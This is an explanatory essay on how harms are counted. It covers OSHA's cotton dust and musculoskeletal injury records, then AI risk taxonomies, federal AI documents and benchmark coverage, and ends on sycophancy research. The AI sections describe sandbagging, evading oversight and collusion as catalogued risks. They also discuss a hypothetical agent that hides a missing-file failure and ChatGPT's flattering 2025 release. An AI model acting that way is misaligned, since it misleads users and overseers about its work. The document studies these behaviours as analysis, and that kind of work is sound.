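According to OSHA, the standard nearly eliminated the disease. The table gives estimates from OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000). The last column shows the implied number of workers, calculated by dividing cases by prevalence.

| Period | Prevalence of byssinosis | Cases | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 20% | 50,000 | 250,000 |
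| Just before the 1978 standard | 12% | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| 2000 review | 0.68% | 700 | 103,000 |

Before 1978, cases fell by a factor of about 4.2. A smaller exposed workforce accounts for a factor of 2.5 and lower prevalence for a factor of 1.7. After 1978 the implied workforce hardly changed, so nearly all of the further drop came from prevalence, which fell by 94 per cent. OSHA attributes part of the earlier improvement to firms that reduced dust once the surveys were complete and regulation looked likely.

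The starting figures are uncertain. According to Publishers Weekly (2001), OSHA estimated in 1978 that there were 35,000 cases, nearly three times the number it later used for that year. Burlington's 1971 survey found byssinosis in 18 per cent of workers in the preparation rooms, the dustiest part of a mill, but in only 4.5 per cent of all the workers tested. OSHA's 20 per cent looks more like a figure for the worst rooms than for all workers, in which case the fall was smaller than the table shows.

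At Burlington, prevalence had fallen to 1.09 per cent by 1976, two years before the standard. Imbus credited lower dust levels, but he also said some of the sick workers had left, received compensation or moved to other jobs. Bass told OSHA that mill workers were afraid to admit they were ill, so the company's figures were probably too low in both years.

OSHA's notice contains no dust measurements from before and after the standard, which would have been the most direct evidence. It reports that many mills complied by installing automated equipment and faster looms instead of adding ventilation to old machines. The capital cost was $153 million in 1977 dollars, while the agency had forecast $550 million. Foreign competition was already pushing mills to modernise, so some would have bought the new equipment anyway. Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard* makes the same point about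 the dusty old plants that closed.

The standard probably still accounts for much of the decline. Prevalence fell by much more than uncertainty in the starting figures could explain. Even if the true rate in 1978 was only 4.5 per cent, a fall to 0.68 per cent would be an 85 per cent reduction. The rules also covered the mills that had been slowest to act.

### Comparing the two countries

Britain compensated workers for byssinosis before the United States did, but later British surveys found the disease in nearly 4 per cent of workers, compared with OSHA's estimate of under 1 per cent. This comparison makes the American standard look somewhat more effective than it was, because the British figures come from questionnaires at particular mills, while the American figure is a national estimate. Dust levels are also hard to compare because the two countries measure cotton dust with different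 instruments, as *Use of Low-Cost Particle Counters for Cotton Dust Exposure Assessment* explains.

The United States had the stricter dust rule by 1978, although cotton unions were stronger in Lancashire than in the American South. Lancashire's unions spent decades asking for dust control as well as compensation. In the American South, the main textile union represented about 10 per cent of workers, and one large company, J.P. Stevens, illegally fired 289 people for union activity. But American campaigners had an agency with the power to regulate every mill, and they needed to win the argument only once, although they then depended on inspectors to enforce the result.

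The state of the industry probably mattered more. Lancashire's cotton industry had been shrinking since the First World War, and owners who expect their mills to close have little reason to buy new machinery. American sales in the sectors that used cotton rose from $20 billion in 1982 to $40 billion in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, so mills there could spread the cost over new equipment that also raised output. Greenlees (2016), in *Workplace Health and Gender among Cotton Workers in America and Britain*, compares Lancashire with New England and leaves out the American South because its industry, labour force and timing were too different.

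The two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much a dust limit achieves beyond compensation. But their histories are evidence against the simple, hopeful view that listing a disease is enough to prevent it. British employers and ministers failed to eliminate the disease in the decades after it was officially listed, and the men who negotiated the listing had worded it so that most of the workforce could not use it. The American limit of 1 milligram was little more effective while fines averaged $34.

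Much cotton manufacturing has since moved to poorer countries, where byssinosis remains an important concern, according to *Byssinosis and lung health among cotton textile workers*, a study of mills in Karachi. China has cut its limit for cotton dust to a tenth of the old level, a change NIOSH credits to a study it funded in Shanghai. That study followed cotton and silk workers for three decades and found that the cotton workers lost lung function faster, but that their breathing improved after they retired.

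## Musculoskeletal injuries: the column removed from the US injury log

OSHA, which set the American limit on cotton dust, later tried to regulate musculoskeletal disorders, a much more common group of injuries. These are painful conditions of the muscles, tendons, nerves, joints and spinal discs, such as tendinitis, a strained back or carpal tunnel syndrome (a trapped nerve in the wrist). Workers get them from lifting heavy loads or repeating the same movement for hours. In the 1990s they made up about a third of the injuries and illnesses that made American workers miss work. OSHA planned to give them their own column on the form where employers record injuries, but deleted the column in 2003, before any employer had used it.

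### How the log works

Most American employers with more than ten workers must keep a record of work-related injuries and illnesses. These include cases in which the worker misses work, moves to lighter duties or needs more than first aid. The employer enters each case on a line of Form 300, known as the log, and fills out a longer report on it. At the end of the year the employer adds up the columns on a summary sheet. Inspectors typically start a visit by reading these records, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases the national figures on a yearly survey of about 230,000 workplaces, according to OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements; Withdrawal* (2025).

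The log has separate columns for skin disorders, respiratory conditions, poisonings and hearing loss, and one for "all other illnesses". An older version had a "repeated trauma" column, which mixed some musculoskeletal disorders with hearing loss and left out back injuries. The planned column would have covered all musculoskeletal disorders except those from slips, falls, vehicle crashes and similar accidents. Employers already had to record these cases, so they would only have had to tick a different box.

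### The repeal and the deletion

OSHA was also working on a much more ambitious rule about ergonomics, the fitting of jobs to workers' bodies. It first asked for evidence in August 1992 and published the rule on 14 November 2000. Employers would have had to fix jobs that were causing musculoskeletal disorders. GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2000), a review for Congress, reports that the rule covered 102 million workers. OSHA expected it to cost employers $4.5 billion a year and save $9.1 billion. The agency believed that half of these injuries went unreported, including half of the 4.6 million cases it hoped to prevent in ten years.

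The rule took effect on 16 January 2001, days before Bill Clinton left office. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had already sued, calling the rule "incomprehensible and unconstitutional" (EHS Today's *Business Hails Congressional Vote on Ergonomics*). Congress then used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent regulation, for the first time. The Senate voted for repeal by 56 to 44 on 6 March, and the House by 223 to 206 on 7 March (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–5*, 2001; Plumbing & Mechanical's *Congress Kills OSHA Ergonomic Rules*, 2001). President George W. Bush signed the repeal on 20 March, objecting that the rule would cost employers billions "in exchange for uncertain benefits" (Bush's *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations*, 2001).

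The column survived the repeal because it was in a separate record-keeping regulation, which OSHA had published on 19 January 2001. Employers were to start using it in 2002. The new administration postponed the column twice while working on its own ergonomics plan, and OSHA deleted it on 30 June 2003.

On 29 January 2010, under a different administration, OSHA proposed to restore the column. On 25 January 2011, it "temporarily" withdrew the proposal from White House review because small businesses were worried about it, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments OSHA temporarily withdraws proposed column for work-related musculoskeletal disorders*. OSHA consulted small businesses by teleconference in April and reopened the record for comments in May (OSHA, 2011).

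The budget law of 23 December 2011 prohibited OSHA from further developing its proposed rule to restore the column, according to Safety+Health's *FY 2012 budget stalls OSHA and MSHA rules*. Congress extended the ban through fiscal year 2013. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 Congress included a section to restore the column, but it did not become law. OSHA did not formally withdraw its proposal until 1 July 2025.

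### What employers and unions argued

Employers objected mainly that the category was too broad to be useful. The Society of the Plastics Industry argued that the conditions in it had different causes and needed different remedies, so a single total could not help prevent any one of them. Other critics pointed out that the definition combined injuries from one heavy lift with injuries from years of typing. Associated Builders and Contractors, a construction trade group, called the definition "vague and subjective" in *Funding Resolution Restricts Proposals on H-2B, MSDs Through FY 2013*. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the causes were so poorly understood that employers could make few changes that would reliably help.

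OSHA accepted much of this when it deleted the column. In *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2003), it reasoned that a conscientious employer would read the whole log anyway, since the log already gave each worker's job and injury. An employer unwilling to do so could not use a total instead.

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wanted someone to classify each case when it happened. Without the column, a union had to go through the log line by line, perhaps when it was too late to check the facts. The federation also argued that national figures understated the problem, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics published details only of cases in which the worker missed at least a day of work.

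If one warehouse reports forty musculoskeletal cases and a similar one reports four, an inspector knows which to visit first, even though employers were right that a total does not identify a cause. The existing column for respiratory conditions also combines illnesses with different causes, as OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2010) pointed out, and people still find its totals useful.

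The argument about cost is less convincing. OSHA estimated that an employer would need five minutes to learn the new requirement and one minute to classify each case, which came to about $1.7 million a year for 1.54 million workplaces, or a little over a dollar each. Many employers thought the estimate was far too low, partly because they would have to change their software. Even at ten times the estimate, the column would have cost each workplace about $11 a year.

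The cost was too small to explain why Congress would ban the work. Safety+Health reported that industry critics also saw the column as the first step toward a new ergonomics standard, and that concern probably mattered more. The concern was reasonable because OSHA had said it would use the totals to direct inspections. Employers and unions seem to have agreed that counting these injuries would make regulation more likely.

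### Did the deletion hide the injuries?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has continued to publish figures on musculoskeletal cases without the column, identifying them from the type of injury and the event that led to it, such as a sprain from lifting. The table combines BLS figures from *Musculoskeletal Disorders*, OSHA's 2010 proposal, Occupational Health & Safety's *The Impact of Musculoskeletal Disorders on the Workforce* (2022) and the National Safety Council's *Musculoskeletal Injuries*. The last share in the table uses the total for all injuries and illnesses from BLS's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

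| Year | Musculoskeletal cases with days away from work | Share of all cases with days away |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 784,145 | 33.6% |
| 2001 | 522,528 | 34.0% |
| 2007 | 335,390 | 29% |
| 2018 | 272,780 | 30% |
| 2023–24 (yearly average) | 242,310 | 26% |

The number of cases fell by a third before 2001 and by more than half afterwards. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the record-keeping rules changed in 2002 and BLS revised its classification in 2011 and 2023. Still, anyone could find out whether these injuries were common.

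The table leaves out every case in which the worker kept coming to work. In 2010 OSHA estimated that employers would have about 1,566,000 musculoskeletal cases to record each year. The 335,390 cases with days away in 2007 were about a fifth of that. OSHA made the estimate to work out the cost of the column. It is not a count, but it suggests that the published figures covered a small part of the problem.

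Employers can also affect which cases involve days away from work. OSHA had heard of companies that scheduled surgery for a Friday afternoon and brought the worker back on Monday with restricted duties. The Charlotte Observer, a North Carolina newspaper, investigated a poultry plant that had reported no musculoskeletal disorders in four years. Twelve people who worked there during those years said they had had these disorders, and two said the company had paid for carpal tunnel surgery.

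By 2025 OSHA had changed its view, finding no proof that employers managed injuries this way to influence national statistics. That is a demanding test, because a plant manager may want fewer lost days on the plant's own record without caring about national statistics. Light duty can also be good for the worker, since someone with a sore wrist may be able to do another job while it heals.

Counting only cases with days away from work understates musculoskeletal disorders more than it does other injuries and illnesses. BLS began a pilot study of restricted-work cases with its 2011 data, in a few industries at a time, and since 2021 it has published estimates for them every two years. In 2023 and 2024 there were 937,620 musculoskeletal cases in which the worker missed work, was moved to another job or had restricted duties. The worker missed no days in 48 per cent of these cases, compared with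 34 per cent of cases involving other injuries and illnesses.

BLS closed much of this gap by changing its survey. OSHA had said in 2003 that closing it would take significant changes. The new figures also include the details that employers complained the column would lack, such as the body part and the activity. They still leave out cases that needed medical treatment but no change in the worker's duties.

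### Hearing loss got a column

At about the same time, OSHA made the opposite decision about hearing loss and gave it its own column. Employers had reported only 316 cases with days away from work in 2000, because people who are losing their hearing rarely take time off for it, and OSHA concluded that thousands of cases were missing from the statistics. In 2007 hearing loss made up 11 per cent of all recorded illnesses, or roughly 23,000 cases.

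Most of that difference must come from counting cases without days away, so it doesn't indicate whether workplaces became quieter or noisier. It does show how much a column can add when the usual measure misses nearly every case. OSHA treated the two harms differently because BLS already had detailed data on more than half a million musculoskeletal cases a year. That distinction was fair for national statistics, although many other musculoskeletal cases could still have gone uncounted.

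OSHA pointed out in 2025 that an employer has to enter a case on the log before deciding which box to tick, so a column can't capture an injury that the employer never records. The column would mainly have put recorded cases under the right heading.

Deleting the column might have affected whether employers recorded cases at all. Many employers called OSHA afterward to ask whether they still had to record musculoskeletal disorders, which the 2003 rule explicitly required. *OSHA kills requirement to count ergo injuries* (2003), a union news report from Michigan Building Trades, wrongly stated that employers would no longer have to list them. Nobody seems to have measured how many cases went unrecorded because of this confusion.

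### Enforcement without a rule

In April 2002 OSHA announced that it would replace the repealed ergonomics rule with voluntary guidelines for particular industries, advice, and enforcement under the "general duty clause". This clause of the 1970 safety act requires employers to protect workers from serious recognised hazards even if no specific standard applies. OSHA needs detailed evidence about the particular workplace to penalise an employer under it. With a specific standard, employers would have known in advance what they had to do.

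Injuries continued to fall under this approach. Much of the decline was part of a general improvement in workplace safety, since musculoskeletal disorders remained between about a quarter and a third of all cases with days away from work. Employers reported 2.5 million injuries and illnesses of all kinds in 2024, the fewest since the current series began in 2003. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026) credited a change in safety culture, fewer COVID cases and OSHA's attention to dangerous industries, none of which is specific to musculoskeletal disorders.

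States that run their own safety agencies can go further than OSHA. California adopted a rule on repetitive-motion injuries in 1997, and Minnesota passed a law in 2023 that requires ergonomics programmes in meatpacking plants and in large warehouses and health care facilities. But in 2011 Michigan's new governor, Rick Snyder, promised to fight a proposed state ergonomics rule as an example of regulation that drives employers away, according to Ergoweb's *OSHA Backs Down on MSD Recordkeeping; Michigan Governor to Fight Ergonomics Regulation* (2011).

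OSHA maintained in 2025 that it had enough information to direct its inspections, citing the BLS figures and the summary sheets that many employers send in each year. OSHA cannot use either source to identify a warehouse where an unusual number of workers are hurting their backs, because BLS keeps each workplace's figures confidential, even from OSHA, and the summary sheet has no total for musculoskeletal disorders.

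Some organizations can get that information in other ways. The chemical company Dow told OSHA that it tracked these injuries in its own database and that their rate had fallen steadily since 2001. The United Food and Commercial Workers union went through thousands of log entries to study injuries in meatpacking and poultry plants. OSHA cited both as evidence that nobody needed the column. But a large company and a national union have staff for this work. Most of the small businesses OSHA consulted said they filled in the forms only to comply with the law.

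The missing column also made it harder to judge the voluntary guidelines. OSHA acknowledged in 2010 that if the column had existed when it issued guidelines for nursing homes, poultry plants, grocery stores and shipyards, it could have compared injuries before and after. Doctors had names for these conditions throughout, and employers had to record them, but OSHA had no total for each workplace to help it choose where to inspect.

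## AI risk lists: which behaviours they name and which they leave out

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics could count musculoskeletal injuries without a separate column for them in the injury log, because employers had to record the cases anyway. Nobody has a comparable survey of the harm that AI systems do. Researchers have mostly counted how many frameworks, laws and tests cover each kind of risk instead. These counts show what officials and companies are paying attention to, but not how often a harm happens or whether anyone has made it rarer.

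### What each list requires

The longest list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 published classifications and sorted into seven domains and 24 narrower categories (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). The categories range from toxic content to "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which researchers usually call misalignment. The database has more than doubled since August 2024, when it held about 770 risks from 43 classifications (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 categories as a checklist and that auditors build tests around them, but neither is required.

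NIST, the US standards agency, added a profile on generative AI to its risk framework in July 2024. The profile names twelve risks and suggests about 200 voluntary actions to address them. The risks include harmful bias, help with chemical or biological weapons, and "confabulation", the confident false statements that most people call hallucination. Misalignment is not one of the twelve. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. WHO similarly asks for evidence that a condition exists before adding it to the ICD. Requiring evidence helps keep a list credible, but new kinds of failure are likely to be missing at first.

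The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, has more force. The EU AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread at scale, to test those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act doesn't specify which tests provide useful evidence, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, point out. Companies can sign the Code to show how they will meet these duties. It specifies four systemic risks:

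- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The Code also lists model characteristics that can contribute to such risks. Thirteen are capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and nine are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as hallucinating. The European list therefore includes hallucination only as a possible source of systemic risk.

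Company frameworks are largely voluntary commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which had been tracked before. It listed five more risks as "research categories", which OpenAI would study without setting the thresholds that trigger safeguards. These included undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

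One of OpenAI's conditions for a tracked category was that the risk be measurable. This is reasonable, because a company can't apply a threshold without a test. But a behaviour that nobody knows how to measure can stay off the list however dangerous it is, and the company then has less reason to develop a test for it.

| List | What it names | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 24 categories of risk | Nobody |
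| NIST generative AI profile | 12 risks | Nobody, though it suggests actions |
| EU Code of Practice | 4 specified systemic risks, 13 capabilities, 9 propensities | Companies that sign, to meet their duties under the AI Act |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | 3 tracked categories, 5 research categories | OpenAI, by its own commitment |

The classifications that Slattery and colleagues collected cover 8 of the 24 risk categories on average, and none covers more than 20. Only 7 per cent include multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems collude, clash or trigger failures in one another, and 3 per cent include AI welfare, the treatment of systems that might be sentient. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has no category of its own among the 24.

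### 684 federal documents

Nobody has to act on the repository, but other researchers have started using its categories for counting. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, applied them to 684 US federal documents. The set included laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents that directly address AI and had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

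Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, scored each document on each risk. It gave the lowest score if the document did not mention the risk, the middle score if the document mentioned it briefly without specific measures, and the top score if the document described clear measures or procedures, which usually took at least a paragraph. General discussion of oversight counted as covering "governance failure" only if the document described how oversight might fail.

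Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each risk:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ 684

depth = documents with detailed measures ÷ documents that mention the risk

Security weaknesses in AI systems came up most often, in 332 documents (49 per cent of the total), and 73 of those (22 per cent) described detailed measures. Misalignment came up in only 38 documents (5.6 per cent of the total), and 10 of those (26 per cent) described detailed measures.

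Of the 684 documents, 10.7 per cent give detailed measures for security and 1.5 per cent for misalignment. The gap arises because fewer documents cover misalignment. Among the documents that cover each risk, the share with detailed measures is slightly higher for misalignment.

Toxic content and environmental harm also appear in 38 documents each. Seventeen of the documents on toxic content discuss it in detail, compared with two of those on environmental harm. A list of risks that Congress and federal agencies had "addressed" would include misalignment, toxic content and environmental harm on equal terms, although the documents contain far more practical instructions on toxic content.

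Nine documents mentioned multi-agent risks, one of which discussed them in detail. No document mentioned AI welfare. No risk had a depth of 50 per cent or more, so most mentions of each risk were brief.

The smallest counts are the least reliable. Before the full classification, researchers had compared several AI models with human reviewers on only six documents. If Claude wrongly saw a mention of a given risk in 1 per cent of the documents, it would add about seven documents to that risk's count. This would hardly change the count for security but would account for most of the nine documents on multi-agent risks. Claude found no mentions of AI welfare, which suggests that it made such errors less often than this, at least in that category, although it may have missed some real mentions.

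The figure for misalignment also depends on how the taxonomy defines its categories. The "dangerous capabilities" category, which appears in 123 documents, covers abilities such as deception and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. A bill about AI systems that deceive their operators could reasonably go in either category, so federal documents may deal with misalignment somewhat more than the count of 38 implies.

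### Coverage compared with experts' fears

A document may leave out a risk because the risk is minor. Judging whether that explains the gaps requires an independent estimate of each risk's severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 categories. Many of the experts are also listed as authors.

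The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. After each round the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons, without names, and could change their answers.

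The table puts Hung and colleagues' counts beside the experts' estimates of catastrophic harm if companies and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations. Hung and colleagues compared the counts with the survey's ratings of how vulnerable each industry is. The table includes four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe, plus misalignment.

| Risk | Breadth | Depth | Experts' average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
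|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 33% | 21.5% |
| Power centralization | 3% | 5% | 18.0% |
| Misalignment | 6% | 26% | about 17% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe haste in an AI race) | 37% | 16% | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 13% | 27% | 12.8% |

The experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, the fifth of the most severe risks, at 21 per cent. This risk is missing from the table because of a labelling error in the appendix to the document study, where the labels for cyberattacks and fraud each appear above the other's description. The number of documents on cyberattacks could therefore be either 112 or 160, both well above the number for misalignment.

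Expert concern and federal attention differ most on power centralization, meaning the concentration of wealth and control among the owners of powerful AI. Experts thought it about as likely as misalignment to end in catastrophe, but only 21 documents mention it and one describes detailed measures. Twelve times as many documents mention competitive dynamics, usually briefly. So expert concern does not predict federal attention very well, at least for these five risks.

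The experts' percentages need more caution than the counts. The respondents chose to take part and rated only their own subjects, and specialists in a danger may well overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The order of the risks is also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12 to 25 per cent, which includes the average for every other risk in the table. But even if every estimate were several times too high, one detailed document on power centralization would still seem like very little.

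The survey can't show whether the absence of AI welfare from federal documents is a serious gap. Its scale of harms included deaths, money, privacy and human rights, but not harm to an AI system, and the experts found the question about AI welfare confusing. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective steps. The estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment then fell by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, and the average severity of all 24 risks fell. The experts therefore expected mitigation to help, but their ratings are weak evidence that any particular measure works, because each expert had to imagine the measures.

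### Why federal documents leave some risks out

Hung and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. Officials can extend existing laws and routines for privacy and computer security to AI without inventing much. Inequality and the concentration of power raise political disagreements about who should gain from AI. Multi-agent risks are new and technical, and it is often unclear who would be responsible if two companies' agents caused harm together.

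These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The argument about disagreement seems less convincing for unfair discrimination, which is also politically contentious yet appears in 87 documents, 37 of them with detailed measures. Unlike power centralization, discrimination is already covered by a large body of law.

Brief coverage of a risk can also be deliberate. Hung and colleagues recognise that a flexible rule may last longer than a detailed one, especially when the technology is changing. They also raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk but adopt no enforceable measures. That would fit the pessimistic view that listing a harm can substitute for acting on it. Readers can't tell from a passage's length alone whether it was kept short for flexibility or is merely symbolic.

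The main caveat is that the collection covers only documents that deal with AI directly, so it leaves out most general laws that apply to AI. For instance, experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but in every risk domain, fewer than 30 per cent of the documents mention the industry. Banks already face many regulations that don't mention AI. Like OSHA's general duty clause, these can apply to hazards they don't name. This count can't show whether general law is good enough for AI in banking or hospitals.

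The collection also includes proposals that never became law and gives each document equal weight, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. The figures therefore measure official attention better than legal protection.

Hung and colleagues worry that legislation is too slow for AI. Their example, which took 664 days to pass, is part of a flood-monitoring act that mentions AI as a possible research priority. This is poor evidence that Congress is too slow to deal with new AI risks, though that may well be true.

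### What the best-known benchmarks test

Companies can test for a risk even if no federal document mentions it, and the European Code gives them a reason to. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025), published a month after the final Code, checked how far well-known benchmarks covered the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities.

The study covered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: five chosen from those that five large AI developers reported using, and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, and a question could have several labels. The model's labels agreed well with those that human experts had given a sample of 597 questions.

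| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

Across the six benchmarks, an average of 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions tested for hallucination. This average weights each benchmark equally, regardless of its size.

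The total for hallucination overstates how many questions test for it specifically. More than four-fifths of them come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a wrong answer, such as the wrong date for a battle, may only show that the model lacks the information. TruthfulQA, a benchmark written to draw out false statements, supplied only 738 questions.

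The zeros come partly from the choice of benchmarks. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning. The other two test for bias and common false beliefs, and would not be expected to show whether a model can escape its overseers. Prandi and colleagues listed a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported using in their survey of the industry, but did not include it in the six. They also left out dangerous-capability tests by outside evaluators such as METR. They knew about such evaluations and argued that many were confidential, so the public could not rely on them as evidence.

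The study makes a good case for its narrower conclusion that, in 2025, a company could not show it had assessed the Code's systemic risks by citing scores on these benchmarks. The study doesn't show that nobody was testing for loss of control.

It also can't show that naming these behaviours in the Code failed to produce tests. The six benchmarks were all older than the final Code, and a month is too short to write new ones. The zeros are more useful as a baseline, since someone counted the questions near the start. There was no such baseline for the care of traumatised veterans.

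### A dashboard for the Code's four risks

In September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues released a dashboard that grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four systemic risks and graded 18 models on them. They used the categories in the MIT repository to decide which benchmark belonged under which risk. The repository has no legal force, but it helped to organise evidence about the Code, which has some.

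Some of the apparent progress from zero questions on evading oversight to a whole section on loss of control must come from how the benchmarks were chosen. Prandi and colleagues picked benchmarks that companies commonly reported, while Emmerson and colleagues picked ones that gave the clearest evidence about each risk. To find out whether the Code led people to write new tests, someone would have to repeat the 2025 count on the benchmarks that companies report now.

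Coverage is still uneven. Two AI judges both scored 12,039 of the models' responses, and 6,605 of those were about manipulation, compared with 550 about loss of control. (The full imbalance may be different, because the researchers graded some questions with a fixed answer key.)

The dashboard also shows how much a score depends on how people ask the question. The researchers first gave each model the published item, but excluded the result from the final score because the model might have seen the item in training. They then reworded the request, changed its tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider. Finally, they put the same request into a longer scenario that gave the model a job and some invented documents.

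A model's average score includes all these altered versions, while its worst-case score uses only its lowest result on each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average, about 72 out of 100, but Llama's worst-case score was 36 and Gemma's was 50. Across the 18 models, worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than averages. If a law required companies to "test for manipulation" without specifying how, a company could choose the higher figure.

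Users can also lower the scores of more capable models, on the theory that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a measure of capability and *w* the weight the user gives to capability, the dashboard calculates

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The overall score of a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 can change with the weight given to capability, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. It is 80 if capability has no weight, 40 if only capability counts, and about 57 (the square root of 80 × 40) if the two have equal weight.

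A human reviewer judged that 83 per cent of a sample of the rewritten questions tested the same harm as the originals, but only 67 per cent of those on manipulation did. Manipulation often depends on exact wording and context, so it is harder to test in many versions than a request for help with a weapon.

In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The researchers state that the dashboard does not certify a model as safe or legally compliant. Readers may still assume that a good grade for loss of control means someone has checked the whole risk.

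### Sorting by harm, cause or symptom

An AI behaviour can also be hard to count because it fits several categories at once. Psychiatrists had a similar problem with the DSM. Since 1980 they have mostly defined disorders by symptoms, which they could agree on more easily than causes, whereas the name "silicosis" identifies a cause.

Slattery and colleagues sort AI risks into 24 categories, most of which describe types of harm or hazard. A second scheme sorts the risks by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it happened before or after release. In about a fifth of the risks they coded, the source of the harm was ambiguous, unspecified or an interaction between people and AI. They have not tested whether outside users would put a new risk in the same category.

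*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, resembles a psychiatric manual. It describes 32 AI "dysfunctions", with diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, human analogues and possible mitigations for each. Watson and Hessami use the psychiatric language as an analogy and don't claim that machines are mentally ill.

A manual of symptoms has practical advantages. An engineer can see what a model did long before anyone knows why, and two companies could compare rates of the same visible behaviour. But the remedy usually depends on the cause. A model might give a false answer because it lacks the information or because its training rewarded confident guesses. A search tool could solve the first problem without affecting the second. Comparing the failure to a human one may make this problem worse if it encourages people to assume a human sort of cause.

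Some behaviours are hard to place under any of these schemes. Suppose an AI agent can't find a file it needs, carries on without it and never mentions the problem. A user might then rely on work that the agent couldn't do properly. This could count as false information because the user ends up with a wrong belief, as misalignment if the agent was hiding its failure, or as unreliability if it had lost track of the problem.

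The agent's developer could count the omissions and try instructing the agent to report obstacles, even without a settled category for the behaviour. But another company could classify the same behaviour as a reliability problem, or not test for it at all, and its customers would have no comparable rate to ask for.

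## Sycophancy: known to researchers, missing from release tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This was an extreme case of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users more than the facts justify or praises them more than their work deserves. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer when a user objects, or praise a hopeless business plan. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years and OpenAI had a written rule against it, but the company did not test for it before release.

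### How training on approval produces flattery

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing. Its developer then turns it into an assistant in a stage called post-training. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a request, and either people or a program trained on people's ratings scores them. The developer then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so agreement can raise an answer's rating even when it makes the answer worse.

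The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra was writing about sycophancy in 2021, when the word still suggested a model with a strategy for winning approval. According to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), most researchers now use the word only for a pattern in a model's answers and no longer assume a motive.

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published one of the first measurements of sycophancy. Large models tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's models and reduced it with further training on artificial examples. Researchers at Anthropic showed that year that the programs standing in for human raters often scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one. When several teams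 challenged chat models that had answered correctly, the models abandoned the right answer 10 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the wording.

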